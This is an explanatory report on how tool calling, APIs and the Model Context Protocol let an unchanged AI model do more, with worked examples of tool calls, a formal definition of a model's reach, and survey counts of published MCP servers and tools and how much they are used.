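# How growing tools and infrastructure extend what an unchanged AI model can do

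## Frozen models, tools and reach

After its training has ended, an AI model can complete a wider range of tasks from one year to the next without changing, because people keep putting more things under the control of software, such as shops, bank payments, rented computers, laboratory instruments and robots. A model that can operate software can operate much of what the software controls. To distinguish this growth from the gains that come from building better models, one needs to know what stays fixed in a model and how a program that only produces text can act on anything.

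### Weights and frozen models

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these numbers. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. When training stops, the weights are stored in a file. Running the model reads the file without changing it, so a model that has answered a million questions has the same weights as when its developer finished it. If it appears to remember something from an earlier conversation, that is because a program put that text back into its input.

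A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change, so its knowledge becomes outdated. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a user who asks who the president is today. A model without tools has a hard time answering because its training data end at some date. Another example is a user who wants all the research papers in a downloads folder moved to another directory and renamed by date. Lambert writes that "model weights alone cannot even attempt" this task. However good the weights are, the model only produces text, and producing text does not by itself move a file.

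Many frozen models stay on their developer's servers, where the developer can alter or withdraw them at any time. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run by anyone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but copies that other people have rehosted or stored at home remain. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls a downloaded model "impossible to retract", and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that researchers often struggle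 even to find out how widely such models have spread.

Some people fine-tune the model copies they download, which means training them further on new data. This produces a new set of weights but leaves the original file unchanged. Anyone who kept that file can later connect it to software that didn't exist when the model's training ended.

### One tool call, step by step

A tool is a function outside the model that the model can use to read, compute or change something. The model can only write a request to call the tool. A separate program, the harness, shows the model its tools, runs the requests and returns the results. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, states that "A model cannot actually call the tool itself." Google likewise says that its open-weight model Gemma 4 "cannot execute code on its own".

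Suppose a user asks an assistant to let Dana know that Thursday's meeting has moved to 3 pm, and the harness has a tool for sending email. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for software developers, divides the exchange into five steps. The harness begins by sending the model the user's words together with a description of the tool, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
name:         send_email
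description:  Send an email to one recipient.
parameters:   to   (the recipient's address)
              body (the text of the message)
```

The model receives this description as additional text. OpenAI inserts it into the system message, a block of instructions that accompanies the user's words, and counts it against the model's limit on input length.

In the second step the model writes a structured request where it would otherwise have written an answer:

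```
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "dana@example.com",
               "body": "Thursday's meeting has moved to 3 pm."}}
```

No email has been sent yet. In the third step, the harness reads the request, finds the function it names and runs it with the arguments given. The function logs in to a mail server, which sends the message. The harness could instead have refused, or asked the user to approve the text first. In the fourth step, the harness adds the outcome to the conversation as text, perhaps the word "sent" or an error message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. The model then either tells the user that Dana has the news or writes another request, and for a new request the harness repeats the third and fourth steps.

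In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) trace this loop to early work that includes *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, and *Toolformer* (2023), by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues. *ReAct* alternated written reasoning with actions and their results. It left the model's weights frozen and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. *Toolformer* taught a much smaller model, with 6.7 billion weights, when to call a tool and with what input by fine-tuning it on text that contained calls to five tools, among them a calculator and a calendar. Adding a sixth tool would have required further training.

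Developers today combine the two. They train a model on the general skill of reading tool descriptions and writing requests, and leave the particular tools for later. Lambert writes that open models have to work with whatever tools their users connect. In the Hugging Face guide, the model receives only the function's name, the names and types of its arguments and a short description, not the code inside. The guide's example is a dummy temperature function that returns the number 22 for every place. When asked about Paris, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights correctly requested the temperature for "Paris, France" in Celsius, received "22" and reported that it was 22°C in Paris. If a programmer replaced the dummy function with one that queries a weather station, the same model would report the actual temperature, with no change to its weights.

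Several tests support the claim that a model can use a tool from a description instead of being trained on it. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (2023) found that models given only documentation performed as well as or better than models given worked demonstrations, and that documentation alone enabled them to use new image-editing and video-tracking tools. *Llama 2* (2023) shows Meta's model using a sequence of tools "despite never having been trained to use tools", though this is one example, not a success rate.

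An AI model can call tools through a standard that didn't exist when the model was released. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which appeared that month, evaluated the Llama 3 family on four benchmarks of tool use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools, came out that November. *MCP-Bench* (2025) then tested several Llama 3 models on tools served through MCP. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of them, scored 96.1%, 89.4% and 90.9% on rule-based checks of its calls. A later open-weight model, Qwen3 30B, scored 99.0%, 98.4% and 92.3% on the same checks, but the gap in overall score was wider, at 0.428 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.627 for Qwen3 30B. An old model can write valid requests to a new tool fairly easily, but it finds it much harder to pick the right requests, in the right order, to finish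 a complicated job.

### Tools that read, tools that reason and tools that act

The email tool changes something outside the model, but many tools do not. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted about 177,000 published tools by their direct effect. Perception tools, such as a ticket search, access and read data. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. Action tools modify an external environment, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. The actuator is whatever carries out the change, which is the mail server in Dana's case and could be a payment system, a hired person or a robot arm in others.

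Tools also differ in the range of actions they allow. A narrow tool does one kind of thing, such as transferring a cryptocurrency. A general-purpose tool gives access to an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a command line. Stein gives the example of a user's Google Drive, which ChatGPT can reach through a purpose-built tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-running tool with the right access tokens. One general-purpose tool can therefore do the work of many narrow tools that nobody has built. Together, a model's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take.

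### Model, harness, environment and delegator

When an assistant sends Dana the wrong time, the fault may lie in several places. Zhu and Cai describe any such system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, which includes the prompt, tool descriptions, any stored memory, password handling and the rules for retrying after an error. E is the environment where actions take effect, here the mail server and Dana's inbox. U is the user or institution that delegates the task and lends its authority to it. Dana has none of these roles. The message affects her, but she neither asked for it nor operates any part of the system, and Zhu and Cai deliberately keep such people separate from U.

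A sentence like "this model can book flights" is incomplete because the ability belongs to the four parts together. A change in H or E can create or remove it while M stays the same. Everyday usage blurs the distinction between a model and the system built around it. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

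Zhu and Cai also separate three improvements that are often grouped together as greater "autonomy". A system's competence improves when the model chooses better actions or recovers from more kinds of error with the same interface, for example by noticing that the address book lists two Danas and asking which one the user means. Its action coverage improves when the harness offers more tools, such as a calendar in which the assistant can move the meeting itself. Its assurance improves when permission, checking and recovery become more reliable, for example because the harness confirms the recipient before anything is sent. A new tool lets a model do more, but it does not make the model's choices wiser or its mistakes easier to catch. In the work Zhu and Cai reviewed, evidence for the first two improvements was often more direct than evidence for the third. Their critical review covers selected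 systems and cannot show how common this pattern is across the field, but the distinction between the three does not depend on that.

Infrastructure can help a model with frozen weights by adding actions and by making existing ones easier to use well. In the second case, clearer commands and more informative error messages in the harness can lead the same model to make better choices.

### A definition of reach

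*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word affordances for the resources and opportunities through which an AI system can affect the world. It assumes that a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and argues that how close the system comes to that limit depends partly on its affordances. The idea becomes more exact if one counts tasks. Let M be a model, T its set of tools and x a task. The reach of M with T is the set

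R(M, T) = { x : P(success | M, T, x) ≥ θ }

R is the set of tasks that the model, with those tools, completes with probability at least θ. Whoever relies on the system has to choose this threshold. The formula treats the rest of the harness and the environment as fixed. If T grows while M stays the same, R can grow too.

The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of success at three office tasks for an old model and a newer one, each with and without a tool for sending and receiving email.

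| Task | Old model, no tools | Old model, email tool | New model, no tools | New model, email tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply to a customer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Send the reply | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Agree a meeting time with four people by email | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.85 |

With θ set at 0.8, the old model's reach without tools is a single task, drafting. The email tool adds a second, sending, without any change to the model's weights. The tool also makes the third task possible, but the old model loses track of the four people's replies too often. It scores 0.55 on that task, which is below θ, so the task stays outside its reach.

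Reach depends heavily on the threshold. At θ = 0.5, the old model's reach would include all three tasks. Researchers do use a 50% threshold, including in a well-known measure of how long a task AI systems can manage, though Zhu and Cai observe that many deployments require a higher success rate. Tasks that must be repeated without error also require a higher success rate on each attempt. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. The old model sends a single reply correctly 92% of the time, but sends ten in a row correctly only about 43% of the time. Adding tools doesn't necessarily extend reach, since a model with a long list of tools may pick the wrong one. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn.

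The table also shows why credit is hard to divide between the model and its tools. The email tool lets the old model do one more task and the new model two more. Better weights add none of the listed tasks without the tool, and one with it. Agreeing on the meeting time requires both the tool and the better weights, so neither has a fixed share of the credit. An experiment can, however, hold one constant and vary the other.

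*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare the gains from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including tool use, with the gains from more training. It estimated how much more computing power the initial training would have needed to match each technique's gain on a benchmark. For most techniques the estimate was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. But the paper also covered ways of wording a prompt, and some of the techniques involved fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It therefore doesn't show how much infrastructure alone extends what a frozen model can do, which is what matters for a downloaded model that nobody trains again.

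## How APIs and the Model Context Protocol connect a model to services

Most tools that people add to a frozen model connect it to services that other programs could already use. Such a service publishes an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to use another. For example, a person searches GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by typing into a search box and reading the results page, while a program sends the request `GET /search/repositories`.

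That request names an operation whose arguments have stated types. `q` is the text to search for, and `sort` accepts only listed values such as `stars` or `updated`. The program attaches a key or token that identifies the account it is using. GitHub returns the results as data with labelled fields, so the program doesn't have to interpret a page layout. Zhu and Cai describe APIs as the most legible way for an AI system to act, because the service can authenticate the caller, check the arguments and record the request.

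### The arithmetic of integration

APIs have no common form. One calendar service may label the start of a meeting `start` and another `begin_time`, and their login procedures may differ too. A developer who wanted an assistant to use a service therefore wrote a connector specific to that assistant and that service, and the developer of a rival assistant wrote another. When Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on November 25, 2024, it wrote in the announcement that "every new data source requires its own custom implementation."

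With n applications and m services, connecting every pair takes n × m connectors. Under a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service needs one server, which makes n + m. For 10 applications and 100 services:

```
separate connectors:   10 × 100 = 1,000
shared protocol:       10 + 100 =   110
```

The figure of 1,000 connectors is an upper limit, since hardly anyone needs every pairing of application and service, and somebody still has to write each MCP server. MCP makes a bigger difference when a new service is added, because that service needs one server instead of up to ten connectors. Every application that supports MCP can then use it, including one that runs an old open-weight model its developer no longer updates.

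### A call through MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the AI application, such as Claude Desktop, is the host. The host runs a client for each server it connects to, and the client exchanges messages with that server, which offers the tools. According to the MCP documentation, the host also controls which connections its clients may make and handles the user's authorization decisions.

Suppose a user wants the assistant to move Thursday's meeting in the calendar, and the calendar service has an MCP server. The client sends the message `tools/list`, and the server returns a description of each tool. One of them might be:

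```
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new start time.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id":  { "type": "string" },
      "new_start": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The host shows this description to the model. If the model asks for the tool, the client sends the server a call, which looks like this without its metadata:

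```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_event",
    "arguments": { "event_id": "evt_481",
                   "new_start": "2026-12-10T15:00" }
  }
}
```

The server translates the call into a request to the calendar's own API and sends back a reply, typically a line of text and a field that records whether an error occurred. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, separates errors in the request, such as an unknown tool name, from errors that arise when the tool runs. In its example of the second kind, a travel tool rejects a departure date that has passed and includes today's date in the error message. Hosts should pass such messages to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again.

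A model can use a service without receiving the password. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a server for Trello, a service for managing task lists. The model fills in the details of a new card, and the server adds the credentials from a settings file before it contacts Trello. A server can also list different tools for different users, for example leaving out `move_event` for someone with read-only access to a calendar. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design of that step to the host.

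### Why a model older than MCP can use it

The host application translates between the model and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so the model never writes an MCP message. The host converts each tool's name, description and input schema into the function-call format that the model learned in training, and it converts the model's function calls into `tools/call` requests. The protocol's scope ends at the host, and its documentation states that MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". On the day MCP was released, Anthropic's customers could connect servers to Claude Desktop and use them with models that had finished training before the standard was public.

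The model itself must be able to follow new instructions in a tool description and write structured output with the right names and types. It must also be able to take in enough text at once to hold the tool descriptions, the conversation and the results. Llama 3.1, whose smallest version wrote mostly valid calls in MCP-Bench, had all of these abilities. It accepts about 128,000 tokens (the word pieces in which models process text). Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, two other open-weight families from 2024, also combined training in tool calls with long contexts. The original Llama 3, released three months before Llama 3.1, accepted about 8,000 tokens, and the tool descriptions from a few large servers could fill that.

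Hosts have since found ways to use less of the context. The blog joe-b-security (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, loads only tool names at the start of a session and fetches a tool's full description when the model searches for it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a similar feature in its API cuts the tokens spent on tool definitions by more than 85%. A better host can thus offer more tools to an unchanged model, as long as the model can search well enough to find the one it needs.

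### From local programs to stateless servers

At its release, MCP mainly connected Claude Desktop to servers on the user's own computer, so each user had to install them. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates support for remote servers, and a standard way to authorize them, to the March 2025 version. This let a provider run one server on its own machines for all its customers. When the provider adds a tool, every connected host can list it without anyone installing anything. Some providers have also removed the setup. *MCP Starts Breaking Things, and the Gateways Move In* (Lane, 2026) gives the example of Neo4j, a database company that built an MCP server into every instance of its hosted database.

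The original Model Context Protocol (2024) was a "stateful session protocol," in which client and server opened a session and the server could use information from earlier in it. This caused problems for remote servers, because a busy provider runs many copies of its server, and a later request might reach a copy with no record of the session. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) explains that providers had to send each user's requests back to the same machine or share the session data among all their machines, which added cost either way.

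The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it, including the protocol version, so any copy of the server can answer it. When a task needs memory, a tool returns an identifier and the model repeats it in later calls. In the specification's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes that string each time it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) prefers this to hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another. However, a model that loses or miscopies the string loses the basket. The July version made existing tools cheaper to offer to large numbers of users, but created no new actions by itself.

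The Skills over MCP extension gives a model knowledge that tool descriptions may leave out. A description may explain what a refund function does without explaining when to issue a partial refund or what to check first. A skill is a set of written instructions for such a job. Jones (2026), in *Skills Over MCP*, compares providing one to shipping a product with its manual. The host reads a short catalogue of the server's skills and shows it to the model, which then requests the full text of the one it needs. A service launched after the model's release can therefore supply its own instructions, which can give an unchanged model some of what it would otherwise have to learn in training. The extension's specification became final in September 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project. Arcade, a company that sells tools for AI agents, reports that OpenAI had added support in August.

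In early experiments by the group that designed the extension, however, models often ignored the skills and went straight to the tools, sometimes failing before they found the instructions. Jones writes that explicitly ordering models to read the skill first helped, but that they followed the order less reliably as the conversation grew longer.

### Converting existing APIs in bulk

MCP servers rarely do anything that a service's API could not already do. Mastouri and colleagues examined 114 official servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on a REST API, the common kind that programs use through web requests. Of the 87 that relied entirely on one, 92% did little more than pass requests to it. The servers also left out most of the API. Slack's API has more than 200 methods, but its server offered 8 tools. Across 42 servers with a published API specification, the median server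 covered 19% of the available operations. Together, these 42 servers included 19% of the read-only operations but under 7% of the destructive ones, such as deletions.

Users can generate tools for the missing operations. Many providers publish API specifications in OpenAPI, a machine-readable format. Mastouri and colleagues built a program that turns each operation in such a file into one MCP tool. It copies the argument names and types into the tool's input schema and writes the code that sends the web request. It also works out from the file which credentials the service requires, so the user only has to enter them.

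In a test of 2,190 tools generated from the specifications of 77 APIs, 76% worked. The failures were concentrated in certain APIs. All 151 tools sampled for Stripe, a payments company, and all 81 for GitHub failed because the specifications did not correctly state how to log in. The specification from ADP, a payroll company, had a placeholder where the web address should have been. A repair program that compared each specification with the provider's documentation raised the success rate to 94.2%, and every sampled Stripe and GitHub tool then worked.

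In these trials the researchers told the model which tool to call and supplied valid inputs, so the percentages measure how well the connectors work. A model that had to choose its own tools would do worse. The number of tools can also become very large. GitHub's specification contains 1,114 operations, and a tool for each would overwhelm most models. Leaving out some categories and merging related operations cut the median number of tools per API by a third.

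### Where the connection breaks

To use an unfamiliar service, a model depends on the service's tool descriptions, many of which are poor. *From Docs to Descriptions (2026)* checked 10,831 MCP servers and counted 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, 3,449 of wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 of descriptions that omitted what the tool returns. Repeated names are the easiest to fix, because a host can add the server's name to the start of each tool name. Only the tool's developer or someone who tests the tool can discover that a description misstates a parameter's meaning.

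Services also change. When a service renames an argument, every ordinary program that uses the old name breaks until a programmer repairs it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an argument that MCP tools escape this problem because a model reads the description afresh each time and can follow the new one. This gives a frozen model some protection, but only if the provider updates the description and has not withdrawn the operation or closed its API. The code between the model and the service can also go out of date. Notion, a note-taking service, requires a version label in every request, but its specification did not mention the label. Only 1 of the 19 Notion tools that Mastouri and colleagues sampled worked, even after the repair.

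A new version of MCP is planned every six months. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what the July version removed, including the opening exchange of messages and the session identifiers that earlier connections relied on. A server that does not support a client's version returns an error. Lane warned that removing session identifiers was the kind of change that "silently invalidates working integrations". The project has since promised to keep outdated features for at least twelve months after marking them for removal, and servers must now be able to report which versions they support, but somebody still has to update the host. If a company downloaded a model and its host in 2024 and never updated either, the model could gradually lose access to its tools even though its own abilities had not changed.

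Even when every part works, a valid call can be the wrong one. If the calendar holds two meetings on Thursday and the model supplies the identifier of the wrong one, `move_event` accepts it, because the identifier is a string as the schema requires, and the reply reports success. Zhu and Cai add that a series of individually permitted calls can produce a result that nobody would have allowed. Under the July version, a client whose connection breaks before the reply arrives must send the request again as a new one. This is harmless for a search, but a payment may go through twice unless the service recognizes the duplicate. MCP standardizes how requests are sent, but the host, the service or a person must still check whether a request achieved what the user wanted.

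### Whether command-line tools make MCP unnecessary

Some developers think the protocol is unnecessary. A model with access to a command line, where it can type instructions to a computer, can call an API directly or use the command-line program that many services provide. Kowalski (2026), in *MCP faces its reckoning as cracks show in Anthropic's universal protocol*, reported that Denis Yarats, chief technology officer of the AI search company Perplexity, had announced that the company was moving internally from MCP to plain APIs and command-line tools. Developers can also give the model a library of ready-made code for a service, so that it can write a short program instead of choosing from a long list of tools.

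Willison (2026) accepts much of this. In a comment from October 2026, he saw almost no reason to use MCP with an agent that has a full command line and unrestricted internet access. He defended it for more cautious setups, where the operator wants to control exactly which outside services the model can use. Sean Lynch, whom Willison quoted in June, said the protocol's real value was keeping the login procedure out of the model's context, and suggested that an ideal MCP might be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". Providers seem to expect the methods to coexist. Lane (2026), in *Apple and Meta Ship MCP Servers*, cites Soda, a company that checks data quality, whose guidance helps customers choose between its command-line program, API and MCP server.

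The choice between a command line and MCP matters more for a weak model than for a strong one. With a command line, the model has to find the right program, learn its options and interpret the output, while an MCP tool lists its arguments in advance. The choice has less effect on which services the model can reach. Lane calls MCP "a second front door onto the same building", meaning the API. A model with a command line and valid credentials can use an API that has no MCP server, but neither method works with a service that has no interface for programs.

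## How many tools exist, what they do and how much they are used

Many developers publish their MCP servers openly, so researchers can count the public tools available to AI models and track their growth. Stein did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, covering the period from MCP's release in November 2024 to February 2026. The number of public tools rose 36-fold, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. How much this growth extends what an unchanged model can do depends on what the tools do, how many work and how many do something that no earlier tool did.

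### How Stein counted and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or documentation, and added servers from Smithery, an online directory. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check the documentation of the rest and reject entries that were not MCP servers or did not clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

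The 36-fold figure is approximate. The growth figures date each tool by when its server was created, but the lists of tools come from October 2025 or, for newer servers, February 2026. If a developer created a server in January 2025 and added ten tools that summer, all ten count as January tools, which makes growth look slower than it was. The data also leaves out servers that their owners deleted before Stein collected it, which makes growth look faster.

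The same language model read each tool's name, description and inputs and labelled the tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled each server as narrow or general-purpose, and every tool took its server's label. To identify the kind of work a tool supports, Stein used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with 18,796 job tasks. The list was too long for the model to read at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad domains, then a group of tasks within that domain, and finally a single task.

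People with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning labelled samples of 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. The table compares their labels with the model's. Fleiss' kappa measures how well raters agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
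| Domain of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Type of payment function | 83% | 0.42 |
| Narrow or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

The split between reading and acting is the most reliable of these. The general-purpose label is weak, because the raters agreed with the model less often than a person who always answered "narrow" would have. The model gave the label to only about 21% of servers, so that person would have agreed with it on about 79% of a random sample.

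### What the tools do

About half of the published tools (50.6%) read data, 36.0% take actions and 13.4% analyse or plan. Action tools' share of downloads, however, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein's shorter summary for the institute gives the starting share as 24%. Among tools released by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular software services drove the early growth, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove the later growth.

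General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, while their share of published servers stayed near 21%. Of the general-purpose downloads, 94% were of tools that can act as well as read.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. Stein also estimated the stakes of the work from an O\*NET survey in which employees report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, tools tended to cover the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorize prescriptions.

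Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicted. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of them handle cryptocurrency. This 34-fold increase is close to the growth in tools overall. The total may include some servers that only prepare a payment request, because Stein describes a chart of the same trend as covering servers with "any tools for payments".

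Tools for physical equipment were rare. Industrial and agricultural work accounted for 59 servers and 664 tools, under 1% of each total, and some of those tools handle only data. But counting servers can understate how much equipment a model can operate. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe ROS MCP, a single server that connects AI models to robots running the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software. It works with machines from robot dogs to industrial equipment and requires no changes to the robots' code.

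### Tools that AI helped to write

AI models increasingly help to build the tools. Stein searched each server's development history for traces of AI programming assistants, such as the signature that Claude Code adds to its changes, configuration files for an assistant, or contributions from an AI's own GitHub account. The share of new servers with such traces from their first 30 days rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was the main assistant in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

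The 62% is probably an underestimate, because a developer who copies code from a chat window leaves no trace. Stein tested the method on 197 projects with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram classified the documentation of 85 projects as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of them. The method had also flagged 31 projects whose documentation Pangram did not classify as AI-written, but those flags may still be correct, because a person can write the documentation for AI-written code. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction, because some developers who used AI without leaving a trace in early 2025 may have switched to assistants that sign their work. A trace also does not show how much of the server the AI wrote.

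Newer models can extend what older ones can do by building tools for them. Suppose a librarian asks a 2026 model to write an MCP server for the library's catalogue. A copy of Llama 3.1 from 2024 might be unable to write that server, but it can call the finished search tool. The older model can now search the catalogue partly because another model's better weights made the tool easier to build. Growth in infrastructure therefore depends partly on progress in models.

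### Counts from later in 2026

The official MCP registry has grown quickly since Stein's study. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted its servers twice, 39 days apart, and found that the total had grown by about 195 per day. *Which MCP servers are actually installed?*, a page from the commercial tracker AgentMarketIndex, gives a more recent total drawn almost entirely from the same registry. The largest count is in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), which gathered 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces, merged those that pointed to the same project, and extracted tools from the source code.

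| What was counted | Date | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Smithery, after Stein's filters | February 2026 | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Official registry | July 14, 2026 | 16,548 | – |
| Official registry | August 22, 2026 | 24,135 | – |
| 17 marketplaces, source code available | published October 2026 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |
| Official registry, through the tracker | December 5, 2026 | 78,140 | – |

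These rows do not form a single growth curve. Tang and colleagues found over seven times as many tools as Stein, but they searched more marketplaces, did not require a star, and read the code instead of the documentation. The registry appears to have tripled between August and December, but this may also reflect different counting rules. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 21,643 servers in an August copy of the registry but 72,606 records of server versions, so counting versions instead of servers more than triples the total.

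Tang and colleagues place 85% of tools outside software development, but Stein finds that 67% are for software and IT. The difference is probably mostly due to how the studies categorize tools. Stein puts all IT work in one domain, while Tang and colleagues divide it among several of their 18 domains, including software development, infrastructure, data, security and artificial intelligence. A tool that restarts a web server could be IT work in Stein's study and infrastructure in theirs. The two figures therefore do not show that developers have moved away from software tools.

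Measures of use have grown too. The MCP project publishes software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code for building MCP clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. The 2026 figure is far above the 14 million monthly downloads that Stein recorded in February. However, downloads can overstate use because many programs include the SDKs as components, and an automated system that rebuilds a program may download them again each time.

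Figures for actual calls are scarcer. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level and more than doubled during August. It gives only the ratio, so the January level may have been low. OpenAI was also giving ChatGPT users more ways to find and use connected tools, and one question can lead to several calls, for instance to a calendar, a mailbox and a document store. Resend, a service for sending email, passed one million MCP calls in a month. Railway, a company that hosts software, said that deployments were among its most common calls, so at least some calls make changes rather than only read data.

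### What a download measures

Stein measures usage by monthly downloads of server software from npm and PyPI, two public collections of software packages. These rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. A ready-made connection inside claude.ai adds no downloads, and a person who installs a server once and uses it every day for a year adds one. A company that installs a server on each of 100 temporary computers adds 100, even if no model ever calls a tool.

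Download counts cover a shrinking part of the registry because remote servers, which need no download, are becoming more common. In Afsar's counts, servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% of the registry in July 2026 to 49.7% in August, overtaking those that users could only install locally. Even in Stein's study, only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download data.

Download counts may overstate the share of software tools because software developers install packages more often than other people. Stein compared the downloads with records of use from Smithery, which include some remote servers. IT tools made up about 80% of the recorded uses, compared with 90% of downloads.

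Download counts also do not show which of a server's tools people use. Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a file management server has nine tools that change files and one that reads them. If 1,000 people install it only to read files, Stein's method records 9,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 uses of a perception tool. The rise of action tools from 27% to 65% is therefore a change in what people installed, and does not show that 65% of calls were actions.

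A few servers account for a large share of downloads. The 13 most popular servers on npm, 1% of the npm servers with download data, accounted for 79.3% of npm downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI accounted for 42.9%. Mislabeling one popular server could therefore noticeably shift the download shares. Servers from legally registered companies, such as Google and PayPal, offered 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study.

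Other measures show similar concentration. O'Reilly (2025) examined 2,874 servers and found that ten of them had 45.7% of the GitHub stars. In December 2026, according to AgentMarketIndex, ten listings accounted for 76.6% of installs among the 200 most-installed. Two of those ten, `color-space` and `e2e`, are general programming packages that software unrelated to MCP also downloads, so few people may use them with an AI model despite their high install counts.

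### Servers that fail and tools that repeat each other

Many listed servers do not run. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried once to start each, without repairs or login details. Only 195 (48.8%) started and completed the opening exchange of messages. Another 53 needed credentials, which a real user might have, and 150 failed for other reasons, some of which might have started on a second attempt. Of 24 well-known servers chosen by hand, 16 started, so studies of popular servers give too favourable a picture. All 2,766 tools on the working servers described their inputs in a valid format.

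Most tools also have substitutes. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 groups, putting tools together if they perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. The groups averaged about 16 tools each, and one contained 18 tools for sending email through Gmail. At least one alternative existed for 98.5% of tools, though about a quarter of the groups contained only one tool. The grouping is imperfect, since only 85% of a sample of pairs from the same group did the same job.

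Some of the repetition comes from copying. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, compared the code of 7,508 MCP projects and checked samples of similar pairs by hand. Between 60% and 85% of the most similar pairs were clones, depending on the measure of similarity. These figures cover only pairs that already looked alike, so they don't show what share of all tools are copies. Kim, Jiang and colleagues also found that ten developers had published 27.6% of the tools.

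Afsar, by contrast, found no near-identical tool descriptions from different authors. The method compared wording, so it would miss tools that do the same thing but whose descriptions differ. Afsar also could not rule out that some developers copy code and rewrite the descriptions. The grouping by function matters most for what a model can do, because a nineteenth way to send a Gmail message adds no new kind of task, though it can be a useful replacement when another server fails.

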